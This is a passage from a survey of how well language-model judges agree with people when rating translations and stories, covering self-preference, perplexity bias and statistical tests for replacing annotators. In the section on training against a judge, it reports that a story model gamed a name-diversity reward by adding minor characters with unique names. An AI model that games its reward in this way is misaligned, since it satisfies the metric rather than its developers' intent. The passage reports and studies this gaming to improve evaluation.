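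The choice of judge may also affect the rankings in *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on Tencent's translation models. Its main scoring method, TransRubric, averages the verdicts of two models, one of them DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. When allowed to reason before translating, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came first by this method, two points ahead of any other model. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it came fourth, although the top six models were within about a point of one another. The difference would be consistent with self-preference, but TransRubric could also have detected a real advantage.

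### Do learned metrics still track people?

In the 2025 WMT evaluation, MetricX-25 did much worse than GPT-4.1 at judging systems but better at judging individual segments, and the organizers tested xCOMET only on marking errors. These results don't fully support the claim by Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere, who cite the evaluation as showing that metrics such as xCOMET and MetricX "no longer correlate well with human evaluation".

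Wang and colleagues cite the same evaluation, along with earlier ones, for the more favourable claim that metrics that don't use references now perform as well as those that do. The 2025 results don't support this for learned metrics either. COMETKiwi-22, which doesn't use a reference, did worse at both levels than COMET-22, which does, and MetricX-25 did better at both levels with a reference than without one.

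Cohere's own data give stronger support for model judges. On 24,000 human-rated translations in ten languages, GPT-5.4 with a GEMBA prompt had a segment-level accuracy of 50.6%, compared with 44.9% for xCOMET and 43.7% for spBLEU, a version of BLEU. Having the judge score fluency and adequacy separately raised its accuracy slightly, to 51.0%.

The WMT 2026 evaluation also favoured model judges. *Hy-MT3* reproduces results for the eight language pairs that the organizers gave priority.

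| Judge | Segment level (PDP) | System level (SPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| GEMBA-poly with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The strongest model judges now led on segments as well as on systems, but the segment-level measure had changed from the one used in 2025 to pairwise difference Pearson (PDP). For translations that annotators saw on the same screen, PDP correlates the differences between people's scores with the differences between the judge's scores. If people give two translations 90 and 88 and a judge gives both 90, this lowers the judge's result only slightly under PDP but counts as a wrong answer under the 2025 measure.

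The references had also changed since 2025, when professionals translated them from scratch. WMT26 (2026) planned to use machine translations that people had corrected or a program had selected. The model judges were newer too, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed to the result.

COMET-22's rankings of whole systems agree closely with human rankings, but those of the best model judges agree more closely. The reproduced results don't include MetricX, so they don't show how the newest learned metrics compare. Prompting alone doesn't guarantee a good judge, since the Llama-based judge did worse than COMET-22 on individual segments.

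### When a model agrees with people more than they agree with each other

In October 2026, Almaghout and colleagues at Apple tested whether models could replace human annotators. They used the ESA ratings from WMT 2025, in which two people had scored each translation. They replaced each person's scores in turn with a model's and used Krippendorff's alpha to compare the resulting agreement with the agreement between the two people.

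The researchers made this comparison for 44 combinations of language pair and kind of text. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of four models, agreed with people significantly more than people agreed with each other in 8 combinations and significantly less in 20. For English to Japanese, its agreement with people exceeded their agreement with each other on every kind of text. The researchers still conclude that models are not yet a reliable substitute for human judges.

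One reason is that human agreement was often low. In nearly all the combinations, it was below 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. Suppose each person's score is the true quality plus an independent error, and two people's scores have a correlation of 0.25. A perfect judge would have a correlation of 0.5 with each person, because only one of the two scores contains an error. A judge with a correlation of 0.3 would exceed human agreement but still be far from perfect.

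Models were also poor at finding minor errors. On older MQM data, the F1 agreement on minor errors was 0.33 between two people, but 0.17 between Gemini and people. For major errors, the figures were much closer, at 0.45 between two people and 0.43 between Gemini and people. As translation systems improve, major errors become rarer and minor ones increasingly determine which system is better.

The model judges failed most clearly on Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, instead. Human annotators consistently gave these translations zero, with agreement above 0.9. The judges gave them high scores because the meaning was right, although the prompt told them to give zero for the wrong variety. Lavie and colleagues found similar failures when systems wrote Serbian in the Latin script instead of Cyrillic.

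Low agreement between human ratings can also point to a problem with the ratings themselves. On Apple's own English–Hindi and English–Thai data, the two rounds of human scores hardly agreed, but Gemini's scores agreed much better with one round than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues suggest using models to flag such cases for review. Their study doesn't show how well today's strongest models would rate translations, since Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025 and two of the three open models ran without reasoning.

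A model judge can score translations more consistently than people without being more accurate. *Hy-MT3* reports that ten TransRubric scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points, compared with 15.6 for the scores of ten professional annotators. But the TransRubric scores came from repeated runs of the same two models, which can make the same mistake every time. TransRubric's choices between pairs of translations are better evidence of its reliability. It picked the better translation 59.9% of the time, more often than seven of the ten annotators, as measured against a standard based on the annotators' own revised scores.

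### Marking errors at expert level

*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, October 2026) reports much better results for models that mark errors. Experts annotated 600 English–Russian translations with RATE, the detailed protocol described earlier. The study used two experts' annotations as the standard and compared those of a third expert and various models with them.

Their best judge, ORBIT-MC, works in two stages. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each mark the errors in a translation, and Claude then merges the three reports. ORBIT-SC uses only GPT-5.4.

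| Annotator | F1 for marking errors | Better translation chosen, by MQM score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 45.5% | 75.3% |
| ORBIT-MC | 52.1% | 69.3% |
| ORBIT-SC | 48.7% | 67.0% |
| GEMBA-MQM with GPT-5.4 | 31.3% | 58.7% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 24.3% | 58.3% |

ORBIT-MC found errors at least as well as the expert, but was worse at choosing the better translation based on the errors and their severity. It matched the expert when choosing by a separate accuracy score and did slightly better when choosing by fluency. An F1 of 52% is far from perfect agreement. "Expert level" here means agreeing with two experts about as well as a third does.

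ORBIT's prompt includes two examples whose annotations several experts had discussed and agreed on. In an earlier version of the prompt, adding examples from ordinary WMT annotations lowered the average F1 from 39.3% to 37.0%. Careful examples may therefore be one reason ORBIT did so much better than the Apple study's models, which were given no examples. ORBIT also used newer models and was developed for a single language pair with plenty of training data. Popov and colleagues chose their settings by comparing many versions on the same 600 translations, which could make the best version look slightly better than it is.

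Tests on five other language pairs were less favourable. ORBIT-MC had a higher F1 than a second human annotator for English to German, Chinese to English and Czech to German, but a lower one for English to Italian and English to Chinese. For Italian, 10.5% of the errors it marked matched the first annotator's, compared with 20.3% of those the second annotator marked. Some of its extra marks may be real errors that the first annotator missed, since ESA annotators mark relatively few errors.

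According to the paper's detailed figures, annotating 10,000 segments costs about $48,920 with experts, $1,720 with ORBIT-MC and $85 with ORBIT-SC. These savings are larger than the abstract's estimate that ORBIT costs about a twentieth as much as experts. A team could use ORBIT to search a large set of translations for likely errors, then pay experts to compare the best systems.

### Judging literary translation

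Models had some of their better results on fiction in the Apple study. Gemini 2.5 Flash exceeded human agreement for 4 of 12 language pairs and fell below it for 6. For news, it exceeded human agreement for only 1 of 14 pairs and fell below it for 6. But these were ESA scores. Annotators who concentrate on errors can overlook a loss of style, as in the studies of literary translation discussed earlier, and a judge that agreed perfectly with them would miss the same losses.

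LiTransProQA (2025) evaluates literary translations by prompting a model with questions developed with professional literary translators. The questions cover literary devices, cultural understanding and the author's voice. The method tracked human judgements more closely than existing metrics did, but it did worse than experienced translators.

A judge of literary translation should therefore also be tested on choosing between whole passages, with experienced translators' choices as the standard. Some pairs should have a more literal version with fewer errors and a freer one that reads better, because a judge that only counts errors would choose the wrong one.

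## How well model judges rate stories

There is no yearly set of human ratings for stories like the one WMT produces for translations, so researchers who want to test a story judge usually have to collect ratings themselves or use votes from an online forum. The first people to use story judges often didn't check them against either ratings or votes.

In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li trained very small models on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written using a young child's vocabulary. They gave the models the openings of new stories and had GPT-4 grade the continuations for grammar, creativity and consistency. Larger models got higher grades, as we would expect if the grades were a useful measure. But Eldan and Li assumed that a human teacher would have given similar grades. GPT-4 had also helped to write the training stories, so a small model could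 get a good grade by imitating GPT-4.

*Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) compared model judges with English teachers. Both rated 200 human stories from Reddit's writing forum and 200 stories by a version of GPT-2, all cut to under 150 words. Like the teachers, the strongest models rated the human stories higher. This showed that a model judge could tell two sources apart when one was much worse, but not whether it could choose between two good stories.

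### Readers, perplexity and a judge on the same stories

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, tested perplexity, human ratings and a model judge on the same 200 stories. Reddit users wrote half of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 3 each wrote 20 stories of 200 to 500 words.

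A mixed group of 115 volunteers rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions, without knowing who had written them. The judge, Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, scored each dimension in a separate prompt because in early tests a story's score on one dimension had influenced its scores on the others.

| Dimension | Readers: human stories | Readers: machine stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: machine stories |
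|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
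| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

Readers rated human and machine stories similarly. They gave machine stories slightly higher averages on ten of the 11 dimensions, but the difference was statistically significant only for authenticity and elaboration. The model judge scored machine stories significantly higher on all 11, including surprise, where readers slightly preferred the human stories. The judge's gap was wider than the readers' on eight dimensions. On elaboration and creativity, it could not score machine stories much higher because it gave human stories almost full marks.

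Llama, the judge, gave every machine story a perfect 5 on six dimensions, so those scores can't be used to rank the five models. Llama wrote none of the stories, so the bias is not a preference for its own output, and choosing a judge unrelated to the systems under test did not prevent it.

Tutone and colleagues also tested whether the judge could at least rank the human stories as readers did. The Kendall correlation between its ratings and readers' was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The judge's creativity ratings also seem to have measured something different from readers'. Readers' creativity ratings correlated most strongly with novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity, while the judge's correlated most strongly with elaboration and not at all with surprise. Chakrabarty and colleagues had similarly found no positive correlation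 between model graders' and experts' answers to the Torrance questions.

Perplexity, measured with a smaller Llama model, did no better. It had weak negative correlations with almost all the readers' ratings, the strongest being −0.23 for effectiveness and −0.21 for elaboration. Readers slightly preferred predictable stories, but a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ranks. The pattern came mainly from the human stories, which were ordinary forum posts, and some of these may have been unpredictable because they were clumsy. Among the machine stories, which were all fluent, the correlation was negligible.

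The researchers acknowledge that the study is limited by its use of one judge and one small collection of stories. It also had few ratings, an average of 2.2 per story. If two readers' ratings of the same story had a correlation of 0.25, even a judge whose scores matched the average opinion of all readers would have a correlation of only about 0.65 with the average of 2.2 ratings. Noise of this size would turn a true correlation of −0.35 into the −0.23 found for perplexity, but it can't explain a correlation of 0.01.

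Two details of the set-up may have affected the comparison between human and machine stories. The readers' scale ran from "poor" to "excellent", but the judge's prompt defined 5 as "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence for the aspect". A story can contain clear evidence of creativity without being excellent, so the prompt may explain some of the judge's perfect scores. Also, 91% of the readers were native Italian speakers, who could choose to read the stories in Italian translation. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so readers who chose Italian were rating a machine's wording of them. This could have hidden differences between human and machine stories that were clear in English.

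### Whether judges reward predictable stories

Tutone and colleagues also computed each story's perplexity under the judge, Llama 3.3. The judge tended to give lower scores to stories with higher perplexity on all 11 dimensions, most strongly on originality and novelty, where we might expect the opposite. This fits the earlier finding that several open models favor low-perplexity answers. But among the machine-written stories alone, the correlation between perplexity and score was very weak and positive.

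*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that judges preferred stories by reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, to stories by models that don't. The judges scored 120 stories written from 20 premises. The reasoning models' stories had higher perplexity under Llama 3.1 70B, one of the judges, so a judge that simply rewarded familiar text would have preferred the others. GPT-5, a reasoning model, also wrote sentences that were 6.5 words shorter on average than GPT-4o's for the same premises, so the judges may have been responding to style.

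Preference training makes a model's own writing more predictable, but it may not make the model prefer predictable writing as a judge. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* uses the same models as judges at different stages of training and measures how closely their choices follow predictability. Each judge chose the more creative or the better story in 200 pairs, all written by models from another family. The later stages of training made the models' own stories more predictable but hardly changed how closely their choices as judges followed predictability. A model that writes clichés may therefore still be able to recognize a better story.

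### Ranking systems and ranking stories

The contrast between system level and item level is as sharp for stories as for translations. *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and three small open models as judges on HANNA, a set of 1,056 short stories. Three people rated each story for relevance, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. Most of the stories came from GPT-2 and other systems of its time.

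The table shows average Kendall correlations with human ratings over the six criteria.

| Rater | System level | Single stories |
|---|---|---|
| Beluga-13B, the best judge | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Best measure that was not a model judge | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| One person | 0.73 | – |

If we ignore ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.70 means that the judge and people put 85% of pairs in the same order. A correlation of 0.25 means 62.5%, not far above the 50% that guessing would give. The 0.73 for people is slightly too high because each person's ratings also counted towards the average they were compared with. There were also too few systems for the researchers to be confident that Beluga ranked them better than the older measures did.

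Beluga's ratings were consistent but differed from people's. When it rated the same stories three times, the reliability of its scores was between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on the criterion, compared with 0.28 to 0.56 for the three human raters. Giving the model judges the detailed guidelines written for the human raters lowered their agreement with people. Beluga's explanations were grammatical, but people found that 31% of them made claims about the story without citing anything in it.

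Chhun and colleagues then used Beluga to rate stories by newer models. It gave the human stories an average of 3.42 out of 5 and stories by five Llama-based models averages between 3.84 and 4.08. They concluded that the models wrote short stories at least as well as people. The evidence for this is weak, because they had tested the judge mainly on ranking much worse systems.

*StoryAlign* (2026) tests a judge of the same kind on stories for which people's preferences were known. The judge picked the preferred story 94% of the time when it compared machine stories with one another, but only 54% when it compared human stories with machine ones. A developer could use such a judge to choose between two versions of a model, but it would be a poor guide to whether either version writes as well as a person.

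### Training a judge on readers' votes

A judge trained on readers' choices might do better than one that is only prompted. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same writing prompt, treating the story with more upvotes as the preferred one.

Votes depend on more than quality, so the researchers filtered the pairs. A story posted early has more time to collect votes, so they kept only pairs in which the later story had more votes, and by a clear margin. Preferred stories were longer in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted which story was preferred. This left 2,480 pairs for testing and 43,827 older ones for training. A small model trained without the length filter strongly preferred the longer story in most cases.

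| Judge | Agreement with votes |
|---|---|
| Llama 8B, trained on the pairs | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 71% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, prompted | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 58% |

Training raised an 8-billion-parameter model from near the bottom of the table to the top. The trained judge scores each story, and training widens the gap between the preferred story's score and the other's, using the Bradley–Terry formula from the section on human evaluation. A second kind of trained judge, which picks the better story without scoring either, did about as well. When it had to write out its reasoning first, its accuracy fell to 72%. Reasoning helped GPT-4 judge mathematics problems, which, unlike stories, have an answer to work out.

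The researchers then tested the trained judge on machine-written stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the judge picked the best and worst of each set. Crowd workers preferred its "best" story 57% of the time and its "worst" 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance as a judge.

A 57% preference is a weak result for such an extreme contrast, though Fein and colleagues take it as a sign that the judge's skill carries over to new stories. If scores and readers' tastes were normally distributed, the judge's best and worst of 64 stories would be about 4.7 standard deviations apart in score. A preference of 57 to 41 would then imply a correlation of only about 0.06 between the judge's score and how much a single reader likes a story. The correlation may be low partly because stories by the same model are so similar. Votes also combine the tastes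 of many readers, which makes them easier to predict than one person's choice.

Other evidence on fine-tuning is mixed. In *An Analysis of Scoring Methods for Reranking*, Deering and Penn (2025) studied scores that a system uses to choose which draft to continue as it writes a story from an outline. Simple scoring methods did about as well as complex ones, and according to Liu and colleagues' survey of story generation, fine-tuning on human ratings brought no advantage. The survey also cites a contrary case, NovelCritique, a model fine-tuned to review novels. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison with LitBench, since a score that works on finished stories may fail on an unfinished draft.

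### Where judges agree well with people

Some studies report much closer agreement. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (October 2026), Solati Dehkordi and Lampos compared labels from Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model, with people's labels for 100 machine-written stories. They reported that the model agreed with people on 89.9% of labels, while people agreed with one another on 91.6%.

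| Label | Two people | Judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the prompt | 92.3% | 90.4% |
| Contains comments outside the story | 97.6% | 95.7% |
| Is complete | 100% | 94.1% |
| Is coherent | 97.0% | 92.7% |
| Genre | 80.6% | 82.7% |
| Tone (humorous, sombre or neutral) | 84.6% | 81.7% |
| Style (description, action or dialogue) | 89.3% | 91.7% |

These labels don't depend on whether the story is good. A reader can see that a story stops mid-sentence or begins with "Here is your story", and can usually name its genre. People also agree on these labels, so the judge has a clear standard to match.

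Some of the agreement is also easy to achieve. For seven of the eight models, the judge called over 99% of the stories coherent, so a judge that always answered "coherent" would have agreed with people almost as often. The researchers did not correct these percentages for chance. The genre and style results are more convincing, although the researchers compared the judge with the combined human label, which is less noisy than one person's.

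Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, show that models agree less with people as the criteria become more personal. Five people rated 200 short literary texts in Persian, many of them a single sentence. Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the same texts with the same questionnaire. The table gives the average Spearman correlation with the human ratings.

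| Criterion | Human texts | Machine texts |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Elaboration | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Creativity | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Fluency (variety of ideas) | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Adding example ratings to the prompt, combining several judges and having judges debate brought no consistent improvement. The poor result in the last row may be partly due to disagreement among human raters, since no judge can match a standard that the raters don't share. The English teachers in the earlier study agreed no better than chance on which stories were likable.

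Averaging ratings from more readers gives a more reliable standard for testing model judges. In *LLM Review* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), nine students rated science fiction stories of about 300 words on five criteria, such as character depth and speculative logic. GPT-4o's scores had Pearson correlations of 0.61 to 0.69 with the students' averages. These are well above the Kendall correlation of 0.31 that Tutone and colleagues found for elaboration, but some of the gap comes from differences in method. For normally distributed scores, a Kendall correlation of 0.31 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.47, and an average of nine ratings contains much less noise than an average of 2.2.

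All the stories in that test came from one small Llama model, so the test doesn't show whether GPT-4o would score different writers fairly. The researchers suspected it might not. GPT-4o scored its own stories higher than any other model's, but they ranked lower on measures of how far the stories departed from classic science fiction.

Another fairly favourable result comes from *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), in which GPT-4.1 mini scored passages that models had written to join the beginning of a story to its end. On 300 passages, it agreed with people only a little less than they agreed with one another. The task is narrower than judging a whole story, since a passage has to fit the text on both sides.

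The Psychological Depth Scale, a harder test that Harel-Canada and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures a story's effect on its reader through authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotion and narrative complexity. When GPT-4o was prompted with several different personas, its scores had an average correlation of 0.51 with people's. That is better than expected from the Persian results for emotion, so a judge's weakness on such criteria may depend on the language, text length and prompt.

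Most of the model judges in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, but researchers already use newer ones. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026), for example, uses Claude Opus 4.7 to give a single creativity score from 1 to 4. These scores are evidence of the model's accuracy only if someone compares them with readers' opinions.

### Training a model to please the judge

Developers can also use a judge's scores to train a model that writes stories. In a common method, the model writes a group of stories for one prompt, the judge scores them, and training makes the stories that score above the group's average more probable. The judge therefore has to tell better stories from worse ones by the same model, the task for which the evidence supporting judges is weakest. If it gives every story a 5, as Llama 3.3 did for creativity, no story scores above the average, so the scores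 can't improve the model.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a grading prompt that tries to avoid this. Claude Opus 4.1 writes a critique of a story of about 1,000 words, then scores it from 0 to 100, and is told to make even differences of one or two points meaningful. The prompt also tells the judge to dislike clichés, "explicit philosophical musings" and overwrought writing. A model trained on these scores would learn those preferences, whether or not its readers share them.

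A model can also raise its score in ways that nobody intended. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos wanted a model to write more varied stories, and one of their rewards was for using different names. The judge listed the names in each of ten stories, and a formula lowered a story's reward if its names also appeared in the others:

$$R = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\nu}\frac{g(\nu)-1}{9}\right)^5$$

Here $n$ is the number of names in the story and $g(\nu)$ is the number of stories that contain the name $\nu$. Suppose a story has two names, one unique and one that appears in all ten stories. Its reward is $0.5^5$, or about 0.03. The model could raise the reward to $0.875^5$, or about 0.51, by adding six minor characters with unique names instead of replacing the overused name.

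The trained model did start adding names, and the number of different names in a group of ten stories rose from 28 to 62. The researchers fixed this by limiting how many names could count towards $n$, which brought the number down to 26 and still reduced repetition. The stories also tended to get shorter during training. With a mild penalty for short stories, the average length still fell from 481 words to 366, but a stronger penalty restored it.

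Human ratings confirmed that the training worked with these corrections. Three people rated sets of five stories from the new model and from two models trained with earlier methods. The new model scored 3.87 out of 5 for variety, against 2.95 and 2.82 for the others, and its quality score of 4.02 was about the same as the better of the other two. During training, the judge mostly checked concrete features, such as genre and completeness, and a story could earn the reward for variety only if it passed at least two of three basic quality checks.

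The judge-based measure also understated how much more varied the new model's stories were than one rival's. The difference was 10.5% by that measure and 31% by human ratings. The rival's stories, which had a quality score of 1.79, were often incoherent or unfinished, and people may not have counted that as variety.

In *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026) rewarded stories for the shape of their plots, using Tzvetan Todorov's theory that a story moves from a stable situation, through a disruption, to a new stability. They turned the theory into principles for two small model judges, compared the judges with human annotators, and used the judges' scores for training. A story can follow Todorov's pattern and still be dull, so even a judge that agreed with every annotator would reward only part of what readers want.

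## Checking a model judge against people and correcting its scores

How well a model judge agrees with people depends on the task, the criterion and the prompt, so a team needs to test the judge on some of the team's own texts before using it. A judge may be about as accurate as a typical human rater and still favour one system, so the team needs to check both the individual verdicts and the totals it computes from them.

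### Why weak agreement is a poor yardstick

As explained in the section on translation judges, a judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other and still be far from perfect. If people agree weakly enough, even random verdicts can look acceptable. Suppose readers choose between two stories, and each reader has a 60% chance of picking the one most people would prefer. Two readers then agree on 52% of pairs ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), and a judge that tossed a coin would agree with a reader on 50%. With 100 pairs, we could hardly tell the coin from a second reader. If each reader's chance were 95%, two readers would agree on about 90% of pairs, and we could easily tell the difference.

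Comparing the judge with the majority vote has a similar problem. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that individual people also disagree with the majority, so even a person wouldn't get a perfect score. An accuracy of 70% might be excellent for one criterion and poor for another. To interpret it, we need to know how well a person does on the same texts by the same measure.

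### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a procedure for comparing a model judge with human raters that gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 randomly chosen texts.

1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each text, measure how closely that rater matches the remaining raters, and how closely the judge matches them.
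3. Find the share of texts on which the judge is at least as close as the rater, $\rho_{\text{judge}}$, and the share on which the rater is at least as close as the judge, $\rho_{\text{rater}}$. Ties count towards both.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether $\rho_{\text{judge}} > \rho_{\text{rater}} - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge's lower cost.
5. Repeat this for every rater. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them, after a correction for running several tests.

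Calderon and colleagues recommend an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 when the raters are crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, because experts cost more to hire.

For example, three editors and a model judge might each choose the better story in 100 pairs. In 16 pairs, all three editors agree and the judge disagrees, so each editor is closer to the other two than the judge is. In some other pairs, the judge sides with two editors against the third, so the judge is closer to those two than the third editor is. The table uses an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2.

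| Editor left out | Editor closer | Judge closer | Tied | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | 14 | 70 | 0.001 |
| Second | 16 | 10 | 74 | 0.004 |
| Third | 16 | 3 | 81 | 0.049 |

The correction for multiple tests requires the largest of the three p-values to be below about 0.027, so the judge doesn't win against the third editor. It still wins against the other two and passes, even though each editor was closer to the other two more often than the judge was. If the raters had been crowd workers, $\varepsilon$ would have been 0.1, and the same answers would have given the judge no wins. A pass therefore means little unless the team also reports $\varepsilon$.

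Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. With a suitable prompt, at least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench, the set of questions that had helped make model judges popular. On a set of news summaries, no model passed with a plain prompt, but two passed when the prompt included four example ratings. Results also varied by criterion. Most models passed on the coherence and relevance of summaries but failed on fluency and consistency, so a pass on one criterion doesn't show that a model will pass on another.

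Researchers can compare judges by their average $\rho_{\text{judge}}$ over all raters, but this average can mislead when most texts get the same score. On the summaries, Mistral 7B had the highest average (0.62), although its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. GPT-4o had a lower average (0.48) but a correlation of 0.54.

### When different people rate different texts

The test compares the judge with particular people, so those people must rate the same texts. Crowd workers often rate only a few texts each, and a reader may have time for only one or two long stories. Omar's team, which includes the three researchers behind the earlier test, found that 11 of its 20 datasets didn't meet this requirement.

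Their new test doesn't need to know who gave which rating. It draws a random sample of texts and three human ratings for each, then replaces one of the three with the judge's rating. It measures agreement before and after the replacement with Krippendorff's alpha. By default, disagreement may rise by up to 10%, so the replacement is acceptable if

$$\alpha_{\text{mixed}} - \alpha_{\text{people}} + 0.1\,(1-\alpha_{\text{people}}) > 0$$

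The test repeats this with many random samples, and the judge passes if the left side is positive in at least 95% of them.

Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement (alpha) is at least 0.2. If people's alpha is 0.1, for example, a judge that answers at random would pass, given enough texts. The mixed ratings need an alpha above only 0.01, and they would reach about 0.1/3, or 0.03, because one of the three pairs of ratings still comes from two people. If people's alpha is 0.2, the mixed ratings need 0.12 and would reach only about 0.07 with a random judge. The English teachers who rated how likable stories were had an alpha close to zero, so this test couldn't show whether a model can replace them.

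With a standard prompt, judges passed in 71 (35%) of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. Choosing the best of five prompts for each combination raised this to 47%. Some of that increase may be luck, because five attempts give a judge more chances to pass. About 100 texts were often enough.

Both tests check whether a judge can replace a typical rater. A judge could pass and still make most of its mistakes in favour of one system, which would distort a comparison between systems.

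### Correcting a win rate

Suppose a model judge picks system A's text over system B's in 60% of pairs, with no ties. In a human-labelled sample, the judge picks A in 90% of the pairs where people prefer A, but also in 40% of the pairs where people prefer B.

If $p$ is A's share according to the judge, and $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the shares of A's and B's true wins that the judge detects, the corrected share is

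$$\hat\theta = \frac{p+q_B-1}{q_A+q_B-1} = \frac{0.60+0.60-1}{0.90+0.60-1} = 0.40$$

People would prefer B, even though the judge picks A more often. We can check this with 100 pairs, of which people prefer A in 40 and B in 60. The judge correctly picks A in 36 of the 40 pairs and wrongly picks it in 24 of the other 60, so it picks A in 60 of the 100 pairs.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges and derive a confidence interval. The variance of the corrected share is approximately

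$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_B(1-q_B)}{m_B} + \hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{q_A(1-q_A)}{m_A}}{(q_A+q_B-1)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs that only the judge compared, and $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the numbers of human-labelled pairs that A and B won. The last two terms in the numerator come from estimating the judge's error rates. The denominator increases the uncertainty when the judge is poor.

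If the judge compares 2,000 pairs, its uncorrected estimate of A's share of preferences has a 95% interval of 58% to 62%, which is wrong despite being narrow. Suppose people label another 200 pairs and prefer A in 80 of them. The corrected share then has an interval of 27% to 53%, which includes 50%, so we can't be sure that B is better.

Those 200 human labels would have been more useful on their own. People preferred A in 40% of them, with an interval of 33% to 47%. When two systems are evenly matched, correcting a judge's scores beats using the same number of human labels directly only if the judge detects at least 85% of each system's wins, even if it can compare unlimited pairs. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes and none was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

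### When error rates differ between systems

Human labels are expensive, so a team may want to estimate a judge's error rates once and reuse them for new systems. If the rates stay the same, this works even when the new systems are much better or worse. But a judge's scores can depend on length, style and familiar phrasing, so its error rates may differ between systems.

Suppose two translation systems, A and B, each produce acceptable translations 70% of the time. A model judge rejects 80% of the bad translations from both. It accepts 80% of A's good translations but only 70% of B's, perhaps because B uses less common wording. The judge's raw acceptance rates are 62% for A and 55% for B. If we correct both with the error rates measured on A, we get 70% for A and 58% for B, which widens the false gap from 7 points to 12.

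The gap grows because the formula divides it by $q_A + q_B - 1$, here 0.6. This quantity, Youden's $J$, is the share of good outputs the judge accepts plus the share of bad outputs it rejects, minus one. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly a correction can fail when $J$ is low and differs between systems.

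Fiedler had model judges grade two models' answers to exam questions with known correct answers. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the uncorrected scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge's $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

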